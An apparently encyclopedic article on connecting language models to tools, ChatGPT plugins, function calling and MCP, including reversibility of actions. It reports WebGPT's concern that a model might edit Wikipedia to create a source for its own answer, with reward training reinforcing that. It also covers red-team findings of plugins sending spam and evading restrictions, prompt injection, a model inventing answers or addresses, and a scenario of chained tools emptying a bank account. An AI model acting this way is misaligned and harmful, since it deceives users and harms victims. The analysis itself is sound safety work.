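# Plugins and API tool use: connecting language models to postal mail, 3D printers and other real-world actuators

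## What lets a language model act outside its text

Tool use means connecting a language model to other software so that some of the text it writes can fetch information, run a calculation or set off an action elsewhere. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and predicts, a few characters at a time, what should follow. Many current models also handle images and sound, but their output is still only data, which has no effect until another program or a person acts on it. For example, a model can write a letter to a landlord, but other machines and people have to print it, put it in an envelope and pay the postage, and something has to pass the request on to them.

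A language model can act outside its text through an ordinary computer program wrapped around it, called the *host program*. This program assembles the text the model receives, reads what the model writes, and carries out the parts that follow an agreed format. Engineers often call it a harness, and the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

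An *API* (application programming interface) is a defined way for one program to request an action or data from another. A printing company may publish an API through which its customers' software places orders. A *tool* is a function that the host program can run at the model's request, often a thin wrapper around one operation of an API. A *tool call* is the structured text in which the model names a tool and supplies its inputs. An *agent* is a model and host program that take several steps towards a goal, using tools as they go. In engineering, an *actuator* is a part, such as a motor or valve, that turns a signal into movement. Here the word covers anything that turns a tool call into a change in the physical world, such as a relay in a lamp, a 3D printer, a company that prints and posts letters, or a person hired to run an errand.

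An agent can do only what its tools allow. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code-execution tool with the right access token. A list of enabled tools can therefore mislead, because a user who never enabled the Drive tool may have given the agent access to the same files through the browser. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a model's authority to act is also separate from its skill, so a model that reasons well may have no such authority and a weak one may hold broad credentials.

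### The tool-call loop

Google's *Function calling tutorial* uses an imaginary lamp with two settings, brightness and colour temperature. A user might type a request to turn the lamp on at half brightness with a daylight colour.

1. The host program adds a description of each available tool to the context, which is the text the model works from. For the lamp, the description gives a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and the two inputs with their allowed values.
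2. The model processes the description and the request together and writes a tool call in place of an ordinary reply. The inputs in Google's example are a brightness of "50" and a colour temperature of "daylight". The room is still dark.
3. The host program recognises the format and checks the call: whether the tool exists, whether the values are in range, whether this user may control this lamp. If the call passes, the host program sends the request to the lamp's API, and the lamp comes on.
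4. The API returns an answer, perhaps the new brightness or an error, and the host program adds it to the context as text.
5. The model continues from the longer text. It may write that the lamp is on or, after an error, write another call.

An agent is largely this loop repeated many times. All the model's information about the lamp arrives as text, so if the API returns "success" for a lamp with a dead bulb, the model will most likely report that the room is lit. A call can also be well formed and still wrong, which Zhu and Cai attribute to meaning rather than format. Google's lamp is the only one in the house, so nobody has to name a room. If there were a second lamp in the nursery, the model might write a correctly formatted call for the wrong one, and the host program's format checks would not catch it.

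### Where the loop came from

Researchers first built this loop for finding information. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the current page and had to reply with one command from a short fixed list, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Any other text counted as an invalid action and did nothing. GPT-3 had not learned the format of these commands, so the team trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser. The team then used human preferences to select among the model's answers, and judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

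The browser could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links, so Nakano and colleagues rated the risk of real-world side effects as very low. They added that if the model could also use web forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training by reward would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it.

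Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had Google's PaLM model alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation. A thought only adds text to the model's context and changes nothing outside it. For questions of fact, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. Its accuracy on a fact-checking test was 60.9%, against 56.3% for step-by-step reasoning without lookups. But on questions that combine facts from several pages, it was 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without lookups and none of the failures with them. With lookups, the largest group of failures was reasoning errors (47%), including loops in which the model repeated its earlier steps, and another 23% were fruitless searches.

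*ReAct* also reported large gains on a text-based household game, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation. It traced the performance to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test task, and found no benefit from mixing thoughts with actions. That is a serious objection to *ReAct* as an account of how to make models plan. The loop is still needed, because a model can use a search result only if something feeds the result back. Van Duijn and colleagues still teach the loop of thought, action and observation in 2026.

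In February 2023 Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, tackled a different problem: how a model could learn when a tool is worth calling, without people labelling examples by the thousand. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and software ran them all. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted the words that followed. Write L⁺ for the prediction error when the model has both the call and its result, and L⁻ for the smaller of two errors, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. They kept a call only if

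L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold they chose for each tool. In other words, the result had to make the rest of the text easier to predict. Training on the surviving calls produced a model that writes a marker wherever a result should come next. At the marker the surrounding program interrupts the model, calls the API, inserts the answer and lets the model go on.

*Toolformer*'s five tools were a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. All of them look something up or compute something. The training method depends on this because it runs every candidate call and then discards the useless ones. That is easy with a calculator, but a tool that posts letters would send real mail even for the calls that were later discarded.

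Researchers were nevertheless already studying how language models could act on the world. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the same month, devoted a section to acting on the virtual and physical world. One project it covered gave a robot a set of small skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up an apple, and estimated how feasible each was at that moment. The language model then picked skills that were both useful and feasible. In another project, a model turned conversational commands into control code for real robots. This work was published before ChatGPT plugins opened the same mechanism to outside companies in March 2023.

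### Reading, analysing and acting

Mialon and colleagues noticed that a model calls every kind of tool in the same way. It writes text, whether that text is Python code that works out a sum or Python code that moves a robotic arm. What the code does depends on what the host program has connected it to, and whoever sets up the tools has to keep track of those connections.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their direct impact into those that read, analyse or act. Reading tools search for tickets, query a database or take a measurement. Analysis tools include calculators, simulations and planning aids. Action tools include those for sending emails, transferring cryptocurrency, making phone calls and controlling laboratory equipment. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* divides the uses of tools in nearly the same way, into augmenting knowledge, extending capabilities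 and taking actions.

Stein applied the scheme to 177,436 public tools built between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to AI applications. About half of the tools only read, and 36% act. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period, mainly because of tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. Downloads count installations, not calls, and around 90% of them are for software work, so the trend doesn't show how often agents use printers or robots.

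Some tool calls labelled as reads can also change or send data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a tool for finding text on a web page that can also save its output to a file. An AI reviewer overlooked that option and rated the tool as having no effect. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading, can trigger functions that do more than read. Fetching a web page sends its address to a server, and that address can contain private data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and found 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action behind it. A rule that stopped only write calls would have caught 18 of these, and one that also treated web retrieval as a possible leak once the agent had read data would have caught all 29.

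### Digital and physical effects

A digital effect changes stored data, such as a calendar entry or an account balance, while a physical effect moves, heats, marks or makes something. With the lamp, a single call leads directly from a digital effect to a physical one, but other cases are harder to classify. Suppose an agent emails a supplier about an urgent need for a replacement part, and an employee reads the message and ships the part. The tool call changed only data on mail servers, and the parcel moved because the employee chose to send it.

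A workable way to separate digital effects from physical ones is to ask whether somebody else still has to make a free decision before anything physical happens. Somebody does in the case of the email, so it has a digital effect with a physical consequence. An order through a warehouse's API has a physical effect, because it prints a label and puts the item on a packer's list as a matter of routine. Hiring a person through an API to deliver the part also has a physical effect, because accepting the job means carrying out the request. The test only classifies effects, and the email can still do harm. Zhu and Cai warn against treating digital actions as a safe category, since cancelling a booking or editing a shared document already changes other people's situation.

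Physical actions bring additional difficulties. Sensor data is incomplete and noisy, calibration drifts, and materials spill, wear or react. A host program can query a database to confirm that a record has changed, but it needs a measurement to confirm that a part came out the right size. Physical changes also have no general equivalent of restoring a saved copy.

### Undoing an action

In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state that existed before it. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on blocking risky tool calls, starts from this definition. For a language model, *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the state into the agent's context and the state of the world. The host program can always roll back the context by deleting the latest text, but it can only sometimes restore the world. If the model has turned on a lamp, for example, deleting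 the text about it does not turn the lamp off.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Their scale has five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
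|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Reading a database row |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Changing access rights |
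| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never act autonomously | Sending a message to an outsider |

The scale puts all changes of physical state in R3. That seems too coarse for the lamp, since a second call can quickly restore its old setting, but it suits most of what printers and couriers do.

An undo command is weak evidence that an action is reversible. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time, while a procedure that merged the versions kept it. The same command can also have different results in different circumstances. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

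Similarly, cancelling a 3D print job halfway stops the printer but leaves half an object on the print bed, which somebody has to clear before the next job. No later command can return the printer and its spool to their earlier state, so the print job is irreversible under the planning definition. It may still be compensable in the ordinary sense, since the loss is a known amount of plastic and time. If the cancellation had arrived while the file was still in a queue, almost nothing would have been lost. The same tool call can therefore stop being reversible once printing starts.

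The email to the supplier is harder to undo. Deleting the sent message doesn't change what the employee has read, and Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible even where the sender can delete the stored copy. A second email might stop the parcel before it leaves the building, but only if the employee acts on it.

It is hard to say how common irreversible tools are. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 tools, 203 of which have some effect, and rates 115 of those 203 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. Methods for undoing actions are scarce in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found 27 that offer any form of rollback, including systems that only correct their own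 stored records. Methods for reversing an outside effect, such as a payment, are rarer still.

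## ChatGPT plugins and the first connections to outside services

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let other companies connect their services to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) presented them as a way to fetch up-to-date information, run computations and use third-party services. The underlying loop was the same as in *WebGPT* and *ReAct*, but outsiders could now supply the tools. *WebGPT* had used browser commands written by its own researchers, whereas a company making a plugin described its own API in an agreed format, and ChatGPT passed that description to the model.

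OpenAI first gave plugin access to a small number of developers and paying users from a waiting list. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a beta began on 12 May 2023 for all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version. Digital Trends reported that the number of plugins grew from 11 to more than 70 after the limited test in March.

### The manifest and the specification

A company that wanted a plugin needed an API and two files describing it. One was an *OpenAPI specification*, a machine-readable description of an API's operations and their inputs and outputs. Programmers already used this format for ordinary software. The other file, the *manifest*, introduced the plugin and gave the location of the specification. OpenAI published a sample manifest for an imaginary to-do list:

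| Field | Value in the sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| schema_version | v1 | Version of the manifest format |
| name_for_human | TODO Manager | Name for users |
| name_for_model | todo_manager | Name for the model |
| description_for_human | Manages your TODOs! | Short description for users |
| description_for_model | An app for managing a user's TODOs | Plain-language description for the model |
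| api | /openapi.json | Location of the OpenAPI specification |
| auth | none | How the service checks who is calling |
| logo_url | A placeholder address | Picture for the plugin |
| legal_info_url | A placeholder address | Legal information |
| contact_email | A placeholder address | Whom to write to about the plugin |

The manifest has two descriptions because they serve different purposes. "Manages your TODOs!" advertises the plugin to users, while the other description helps the model determine whether the plugin suits a request. Neither lists the plugin's operations, so a user would have to open the OpenAPI specification to find out whether the plugin can delete items or only show them. The sample also has no login, which keeps it short, but a real to-do service would need one to identify whose list to change.

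The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison published two files that connected ChatGPT to Datasette, his open-source software for putting databases online (*I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, 2023). His specification contained a single operation, which ran a query in the database language SQL and returned the result. Its inputs were the query and a setting for the result's structure that allowed only one value. When Willison asked which Datasette plugins were most popular, the model wrote a query for the five with the most stars, ChatGPT sent it to the Datasette site, and the model turned the returned rows into a readable reply.

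In Willison's manifest, the description for people was one short sentence about running SQL. The description for the model was a paragraph of instructions, including a command to avoid and one to use instead. He had added these two instructions because the model kept trying the first command, and he repeated the ban several times before he began to suspect that ChatGPT had loaded his file only once and was not picking up his corrections. The instructions were harmless, but a user who read only the description for people would not have known about them.

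Willison also found that the model invented answers after it had looked up the real ones. He theorized that ChatGPT silently cut long results to fit the model's context, and that the model then made up the missing part. This is a serious fault in a tool for querying databases, and in a tool that places orders it could produce a false delivery date.

Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation, and ChatGPT added the documentation for those plugins to the model's context. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* quotes OpenAI's description of the model as "an intelligent API caller", which works from an API specification and a plain-language explanation of when to use the API. Enabling a plugin therefore gave the model general permission to call that service whenever the conversation seemed to require it, even if the user didn't ask for the plugin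 by name.

### The first partners

Twelve companies built the first plugins: Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Judging by the companies' businesses, three of the plugins mainly supplied information or calculation. FiscalNote sells data on law and policy, Speak teaches languages, and Wolfram answers mathematical and factual questions.

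Seven of the plugins might either look something up or change something: Expedia and KAYAK (travel), OpenTable (restaurant reservations), Instacart (groceries), Klarna and Shopify (online shopping), and Milo (organising family life). We can't tell which from the company's business alone. A restaurant plugin could make a booking, or it could return a list of free tables with a link and leave the booking to the user. OpenAI expected a range of uses, from browsing product catalogues to booking flights and ordering food.

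The other two, Slack and Zapier, were the most obvious candidates for taking actions outside the chat. Slack is a messaging service for colleagues, so a plugin with permission to post there could message people outside the conversation. Zapier is an automation service that links other companies' software, for example by copying each new order from a web shop into a spreadsheet.

Zapier extended ChatGPT's reach more than any other partner. Eleven of the partners offered their own services, while Zapier could pass a request on to any application that it supported and the user had connected. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad (2023), put the total at over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. Zapier had already connected to these apps' APIs, so the companies behind them didn't each have to write a manifest. Two people with the Zapier plugin enabled could have given ChatGPT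 entirely different abilities, depending on which accounts they had linked, so the plugin's name gave a user little idea of what the model could do.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also gave its language model access to Zapier, about a week after OpenAI's announcement. This let the model act in more than 5,000 apps, much the same collection of outside services that OpenAI had connected to its own model.

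None of the twelve partners was a postal or 3D-printing company. The closest to an actuator was probably Instacart, since a completed grocery order sends somebody to fill bags and deliver them. Zapier's totals cover apps and actions without sorting them, so they don't show how many connected to a letter printer or a workshop. There is therefore little evidence of mail or fabrication through plugins in 2023. The design allowed for such uses, because a company that prints letters would have needed the same two files as a to-do list, or neither if Zapier already supported it.

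### A plugin that sent a text message

In the best-documented early example of a plugin acting on the world, Stephen Wolfram used a ChatGPT plugin to send himself a text message. His *Instant Plugins for ChatGPT*, published on 27 April 2023, describes the example and introduces the kit he used to make the plugin in his company's programming language. He said the kit could produce a basic plugin in under a minute.

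1. Wolfram wrote a short function that sends a text message to whoever has set up the plugin.
2. One command turned the function into a web API and generated the manifest and OpenAPI specification, mostly from default values.
3. He pasted the plugin's address into a form in ChatGPT, which fetched the manifest and followed it to the specification.
4. When a conversation began, ChatGPT added a passage on how to call the plugin to the *system prompt*, the instructions at the start of the model's context.
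5. He typed "send me a message", and the model wrote a tool call. ChatGPT stopped generating text, sent the request to the API and added the result to the context. A text message then arrived, with some embellishment by the model.

The plugin sent messages only to its owner, so the model could write something odd but could not send it to a stranger. If Wolfram had also made the phone number an input, the model would have chosen the recipient, and the other steps would have stayed the same.

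In another of Wolfram's examples, a plugin lightened and altered colours. The model used only the names of the operation and its inputs to work out which part of a request was the colour and which was the amount. It needed more explanation for harder requests, and even then, when Wolfram asked about the colours of Iceland, it failed at first and then corrected itself.

At the launch, OpenAI said that plugins were for calling APIs on companies' servers and that it was still exploring plugins that would run on a user's own device. Five weeks later, Wolfram's kit could already run plugins on the user's computer. The ChatGPT web page, running in the user's browser, sent requests to a small server program on the same computer. Wolfram used this setup to have ChatGPT take his picture with the computer's camera, open a document on his screen and play a tune through his speakers. A program that controlled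 a 3D printer could have received requests in the same way.

The tune plugin also had to return text confirming that it had run because, as Wolfram noted, ChatGPT could not detect this by itself. The model would have received the same confirmation with the speakers switched off, as with the lamp and its dead bulb.

Another plugin scheduled reminders by email or text. ChatGPT used it to queue a series of tasks, and Wolfram then received an animal joke by email about every ten seconds. The emails kept arriving after the tool call had ended. To stop them, someone would have had to cancel the schedule, because closing the conversation would have had no effect.

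### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI ran two further tools itself, a web browser and a code interpreter, and put tighter limits on both. It allowed the browser to make GET requests, which ask a server for something such as a page, but not POST requests, which submit something such as a completed form. The browser could therefore retrieve information but not carry out transactions. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some safety risks without eliminating them. A GET request still sends data to the server, and each of Willison's database queries travelled inside one.

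The browsing tool could only read web pages, but OpenAI still switched it off on 3 July 2023 because it could display content in ways the company didn't want, for example by reproducing the full text of a page on request. OpenAI began restoring the feature on 27 September.

The model wrote Python programs, which the code interpreter ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage faulty or malicious code can do. A program's working state lasted for the whole conversation, and users could upload files and download results, but the code could not reach the internet. OpenAI said this was to prevent "unintended side-effects in the real world". It accepted that the restriction made the tool less useful but called it the right initial trade-off. OpenAI intended third-party plugins to be the safer way to connect the model to the outside world.

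The day after the launch, davidad pointed out that OpenAI had cut its sandbox off from the internet so that AI-written code would have no direct effects in the world, but had also partnered with Zapier to let the same AI carry out tens of thousands of actions. One person replied that Zapier's actions could surely include things close to code, and gave a 40% chance that somebody would rig up access to code within a couple of weeks.

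OpenAI had a reasonable case for treating the code interpreter and plugins differently. An interpreter with internet access could send any request to any address, and nobody could list in advance what it might do. A plugin offers a fixed set of operations, and the company behind it can refuse a call. OpenAI's release notes list browsing, the code interpreter and third-party plugins as three separate experimental versions of ChatGPT, which suggests that code in the sandbox could not pass its results directly to Zapier.

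But 50,000 operations are too many for anyone to review one by one, and a fixed operation such as sending an email can do harm without any code. The sandbox also limited only OpenAI's own interpreter, so outside developers had to decide for themselves whether to build a riskier one. Wolfram noted that a developer could write a plugin that let ChatGPT run any code on the developer's own computer. He thought this would take some bravery, joked about "Skynet risk", and used narrower functions in his examples.

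### The dispute over risk

Before the launch, OpenAI used *red-teaming*, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. They also managed *prompt injection*, in which a model wrongly treats text it reads, for example on a web page, as an instruction. OpenAI said it had used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users more of what plugins were doing, and release them gradually. In later outside research, *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins*, Iqbal reported plugins that showed the potential for several kinds of attack.

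The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, objected to the whole approach. One long-standing proposal for controlling a very capable AI is to keep it in a "box", where it can only produce text and a person has to carry out anything it suggests. The Center argued that plugins did the opposite and set a precedent for later systems that might be much harder to control. It noted that an OpenAI cofounder had once said the company would be much more cautious about POST requests, and complained that models could now take increasingly risky actions without human oversight.

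The phrase "without human oversight" is somewhat overstated, because users chose their plugins and OpenAI intended actions to follow from a user's explicit request. But enabling a plugin does not mean approving each action taken through it, such as a particular purchase. The argument from precedent did not depend on how capable ChatGPT was in 2023, so pointing out the model's weaknesses did not answer it.

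The Center also warned that other models, including ones with weaker safety training, could use the infrastructure built for ChatGPT. Willison noticed that other companies' manifests, such as Wolfram's, were easy to find because each service put its manifest at a standard address on its own website. Any host program could read these files and offer the same tools to a different model. A service could still block such programs by requiring a login, but Willison's own plugin and OpenAI's sample did not require one.

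The Center's last complaint was that OpenAI's move had probably put competitive pressure on Anthropic to connect its model to Zapier. The timing fits, but a week is a short time to plan and build a response, and Anthropic may already have been working on the connection.

The main reply was that plugins added nothing new. One person answering davidad asked what they made possible that the API had not. OpenAI already sold access to its models through an API, so any programmer could write a host program that sent the model's output to Zapier, a mail service or a motor. Willison, for example, had already written a simple version of the *ReAct* loop in Python that let a programmer register several tools for the model to use, and he described it as similar to the plugin mechanism. OpenAI acknowledged that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas.

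Critics of that reply said that OpenAI had changed the model as well as the software around it. If OpenAI had trained the model to use plugins, they argued, it had supplied a skill that outside programmers could only approximate with written instructions. OpenAI's notes for 23 March 2023 partly support this. They describe the third-party plugin version of ChatGPT as "an experimental model that knows when and how to use external plugins", and the notes for the May beta use nearly the same words. A separate model with this skill implies some special training, but OpenAI did not say in them what the training consisted of or how much difference it made.

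Any such training seems to have been general. OpenAI could not have trained the model on Willison's Datasette plugin, which he built after the launch, or on Wolfram's invented colour operation, yet the model used both from their descriptions, with some mistakes. A general skill arguably matters more than practice with twelve partners' plugins, because the model can apply it to services that do not yet exist.

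The reply about API access was right about what a skilled programmer could do in March 2023, but weaker on how many people would do it. Before plugins, anyone who wanted a model to send messages had to find or write a host program, obtain keys and keep the program running. From May, a ChatGPT subscriber could pick a plugin from a store and install it with a click. Plugins also gave companies a reason to write descriptions for models, because they could reach ChatGPT's users that way.

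Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, describe a larger-scale plan that Microsoft researchers announced in March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4. The researchers planned to compile millions of APIs for language models to use, including ones for ordering a pizza, solving physics equations and controlling the television in a living room. Schneier and Sanders wrote that suddenly giving the models of the day access to all of these would be a little like letting a toddler loose in a weapons depot.

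Schneier and Sanders thought the risk depended on the kind of tool. Looking up information, making calculations and reading sensors carried a little risk. Sending messages to people other than the user, or operating physical objects such as locks and machines, carried much more, and combining the two groups made each more dangerous. In one of their scenarios, a model finds somebody's phone number, records their voice during a call, guesses which bank they use, imitates them to reset a password and empties the account. Each step needs only a simple tool, such as a search engine or a voice synthesiser. Their analysis is a more practical guide than the argument over whether plugins were new, because a host program's designer can check which tools are available together.

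### The end of the plugin system

The third-party plugins lasted about a year. By June 2023 there were signs that people were not using them much. Willison, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, relayed OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that plugins had not yet shown product-market fit (evidence that enough people want a product). The remark came from a blog post that its publisher had since withdrawn, and Gizmodo later reported that OpenAI had asked the publisher to remove the post.

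Willison used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not kept up with any third-party plugin. He quoted the writer Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer a model there by chatting. That applies well to booking a table but less to a job with many small steps, such as writing to forty tenants, where the clicks add up.

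On 6 November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that combine instructions, extra knowledge and chosen skills. Plugins disappeared from ChatGPT's home screen the same day, according to Gizmodo, although OpenAI's head of developer relations told worried developers that plugins weren't going away yet. In a forum thread titled *Are plugins no longer available?*, one developer pointed out that, according to OpenAI's technical documentation, the GPT marketplace "will supersede the plugin store". Another developer, who made plugins for clients, asked OpenAI to keep the old store open until the new one was ready.

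The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. According to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March, but could continue existing conversations until 9 April. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's reasons, which were that GPTs had allowed it to make many improvements that plugin users had asked for, and that GPTs now had "full feature parity" with plugins as well as new features.

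These reasons concern the product and don't support the idea that OpenAI withdrew plugins because of the risks. OpenAI kept the connections to outside services. Its *Introducing GPTs* explains that a GPT could use third-party APIs and that users could choose whether to send data to them. Zapier also moved its users off plugins and now directs them to a Model Context Protocol connection that covers more than 9,000 apps.

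OpenAI now uses the name "plugins" for a different feature. In July 2026 it opened a Plugin Directory in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes the new plugins as packages that can contain written instructions for a task, connections to outside services, or both. That September, OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs, which had replaced the original plugins, and to help their users move to the new plugins.

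## Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

Two mechanisms took over the role of the 2023 plugins. Function calling, which OpenAI released while plugins were still in beta, lets programmers connect a model to their own code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets the maker of a tool offer it to many AI applications at once.

### Function calling

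On 13 June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a function was needed and to write the call in a fixed format. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) presented this as a more reliable way to connect its models to outside tools. Critics of plugins had seen a gap between ChatGPT and outside programmers' own software. The release narrowed that gap because any programmer who paid for the API could now use a model trained to call functions.

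The developer describes each function in *JSON Schema*, a standard way to list the fields that a piece of data must have and the type of each. (JSON itself is a plain-text format for named values.) One of OpenAI's examples was the request "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday", for a function with two inputs, a recipient and a message. In OpenAI's current format, its schema might look like this:

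```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   {"type": "string", "description": "Recipient's email address"},
      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Text of the message"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
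  "strict": true
}
```

The model could then return this call, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "anya@example.com",
    "body": "Would you like to get coffee next Friday?"
  }
}
```

When a model calls a function to send an email, the email is sent only if the developer's code executes the call. OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, tells developers that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result". The developer's code could also hold the call for approval or discard it.

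A program can check this call against the schema without understanding email. It would reject a call with no message, a number in place of the address, or an extra field that copied in a third person. In 2023 the model usually followed the schema but could still break it. OpenAI now has a strict mode that limits the model to output that fits the schema, so no call should have a missing field. Strict mode makes every field compulsory, so a developer who wants an optional one has to allow an empty value.

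That can hide a gap in the request. Suppose the user never gave Anya's address. The model can ask for it, but if it writes a strict call instead, it has to put some text in the "to" field, and an invented address fits the schema as well as a real one. The risk is probably greater if the developer uses the setting that forces the model to call a function.

The schema also can't check whether an address belongs to the person the user meant. If the user knows two people called Anya, either one's address passes. Both would still pass if the system also required a properly formed email address or tested whether the mailbox exists. If the model chose the wrong Anya, she would receive the invitation and the function would report success.

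Developers can reduce such mistakes by giving the model less to fill in. OpenAI advises them not to ask the model for anything the program already knows. If a user has selected an order and wants a refund, for example, the code should supply the order number. OpenAI also recommends inputs that rule out contradictory calls. A lamp function should have a single on-or-off input, because separate true-or-false inputs for "on" and "off" would let the model set both to true.

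Neither technique helps when the program has only a first name. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI advised but did not require developers to ask for the user's confirmation before their software emails anyone, publishes a post or buys something. It also acknowledged the risk of prompt injection through a tool's output and recommended using information only from trusted tools.

Function descriptions take up space in the model's context, and OpenAI charges for them as input. The company suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a short list. Its newer models can search a larger collection and load a description when they need it, which makes a collection the size of Zapier's 50,000 actions more manageable. A model may also return several calls at once. This is convenient for checking the weather in two cities but risky if the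 second action depends on the result of the first, so developers can restrict the model to one call at a time.

### How MCP connects an application to a tool

With function calling alone, each developer still had to write the code behind every function. Connecting five applications to forty services takes 5 × 40 = 200 connectors, or N × M for N applications and M services. With a common protocol, each application implements the protocol once and each service needs one program that offers its tools, for a total of 5 + 40 = 45 pieces of software, or N + M. Plugins had already given services a common format, but OpenAI had designed it for ChatGPT alone.

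MCP divides the work among three kinds of software. The *host* is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor, and corresponds to the host program described earlier. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data. A *client* runs inside the host and handles the connection to one server, so the host needs a separate client for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the code editor Visual Studio Code, which creates one client for a server that reports software errors and another for a server that opens files.

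An MCP server can be local or remote. A *local* server runs on the user's own computer, exchanges messages directly with the host there, and usually serves one client. It suits a device on the user's desk or home network, such as a 3D printer, and resembles the small program that Wolfram used to run plugins on his own computer. A *remote* server receives requests over the internet and usually serves many clients, so it suits a company that sells a service such as printing and posting letters.

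Until July 2026, a connection began with a handshake. The client sent an "initialize" request with its name, protocol version and supported optional features. The server replied with the same information about itself, and the client confirmed it was ready. Under the original Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, this opened a continuing session between the two.

Sessions caused trouble for busy remote services, which run many copies of the same server program and divide the requests among them. A client had to send every request to the copy that had opened its session, and operators often needed a shared record of all the sessions. The specification of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's list of features, so any copy can answer it. A client can optionally send a "server/discover" request to learn what a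 server supports.

The following trace uses the current version and a hypothetical server for a house with two lamps. It leaves out version details and message numbers.

| From | To | Simplified message |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Server | `{"method": "tools/list"}` |
| Server | Client | `{"tools": [{"name": "set_lamp", "description": "Set a lamp's brightness", "inputSchema": {"room": "text", "brightness": "0 to 100"}}]}` |
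| Host | Model | The tool's description and the user's request to dim the nursery lamp to half |
| Model | Host | `{"name": "set_lamp", "arguments": {"room": "nursery", "brightness": 50}}` |
| Client | Server | `{"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "set_lamp", "arguments": {"room": "nursery", "brightness": 50}}}` |
| Server | Lamp's API | A request in the lamp maker's own format |
| Server | Client | `{"content": "Nursery lamp set to 50%", "isError": false}` |
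| Host | Model | The result, as text |

The host turns the MCP server's list of tools into function descriptions, the model writes an ordinary function call, and the client repackages it for the server, so the model does not need to handle MCP messages. MCP and function calling therefore work together. Microsoft's *Retrieve a model response* lists them as options for the same request, with MCP for third-party systems and function calls for the developer's own code.

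If the model's call specifies a brightness of 500, the server should refuse and describe the problem in its result. The host can pass that text to the model, which may try again with a lower number. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a different kind of error, which models are less likely to be able to correct.

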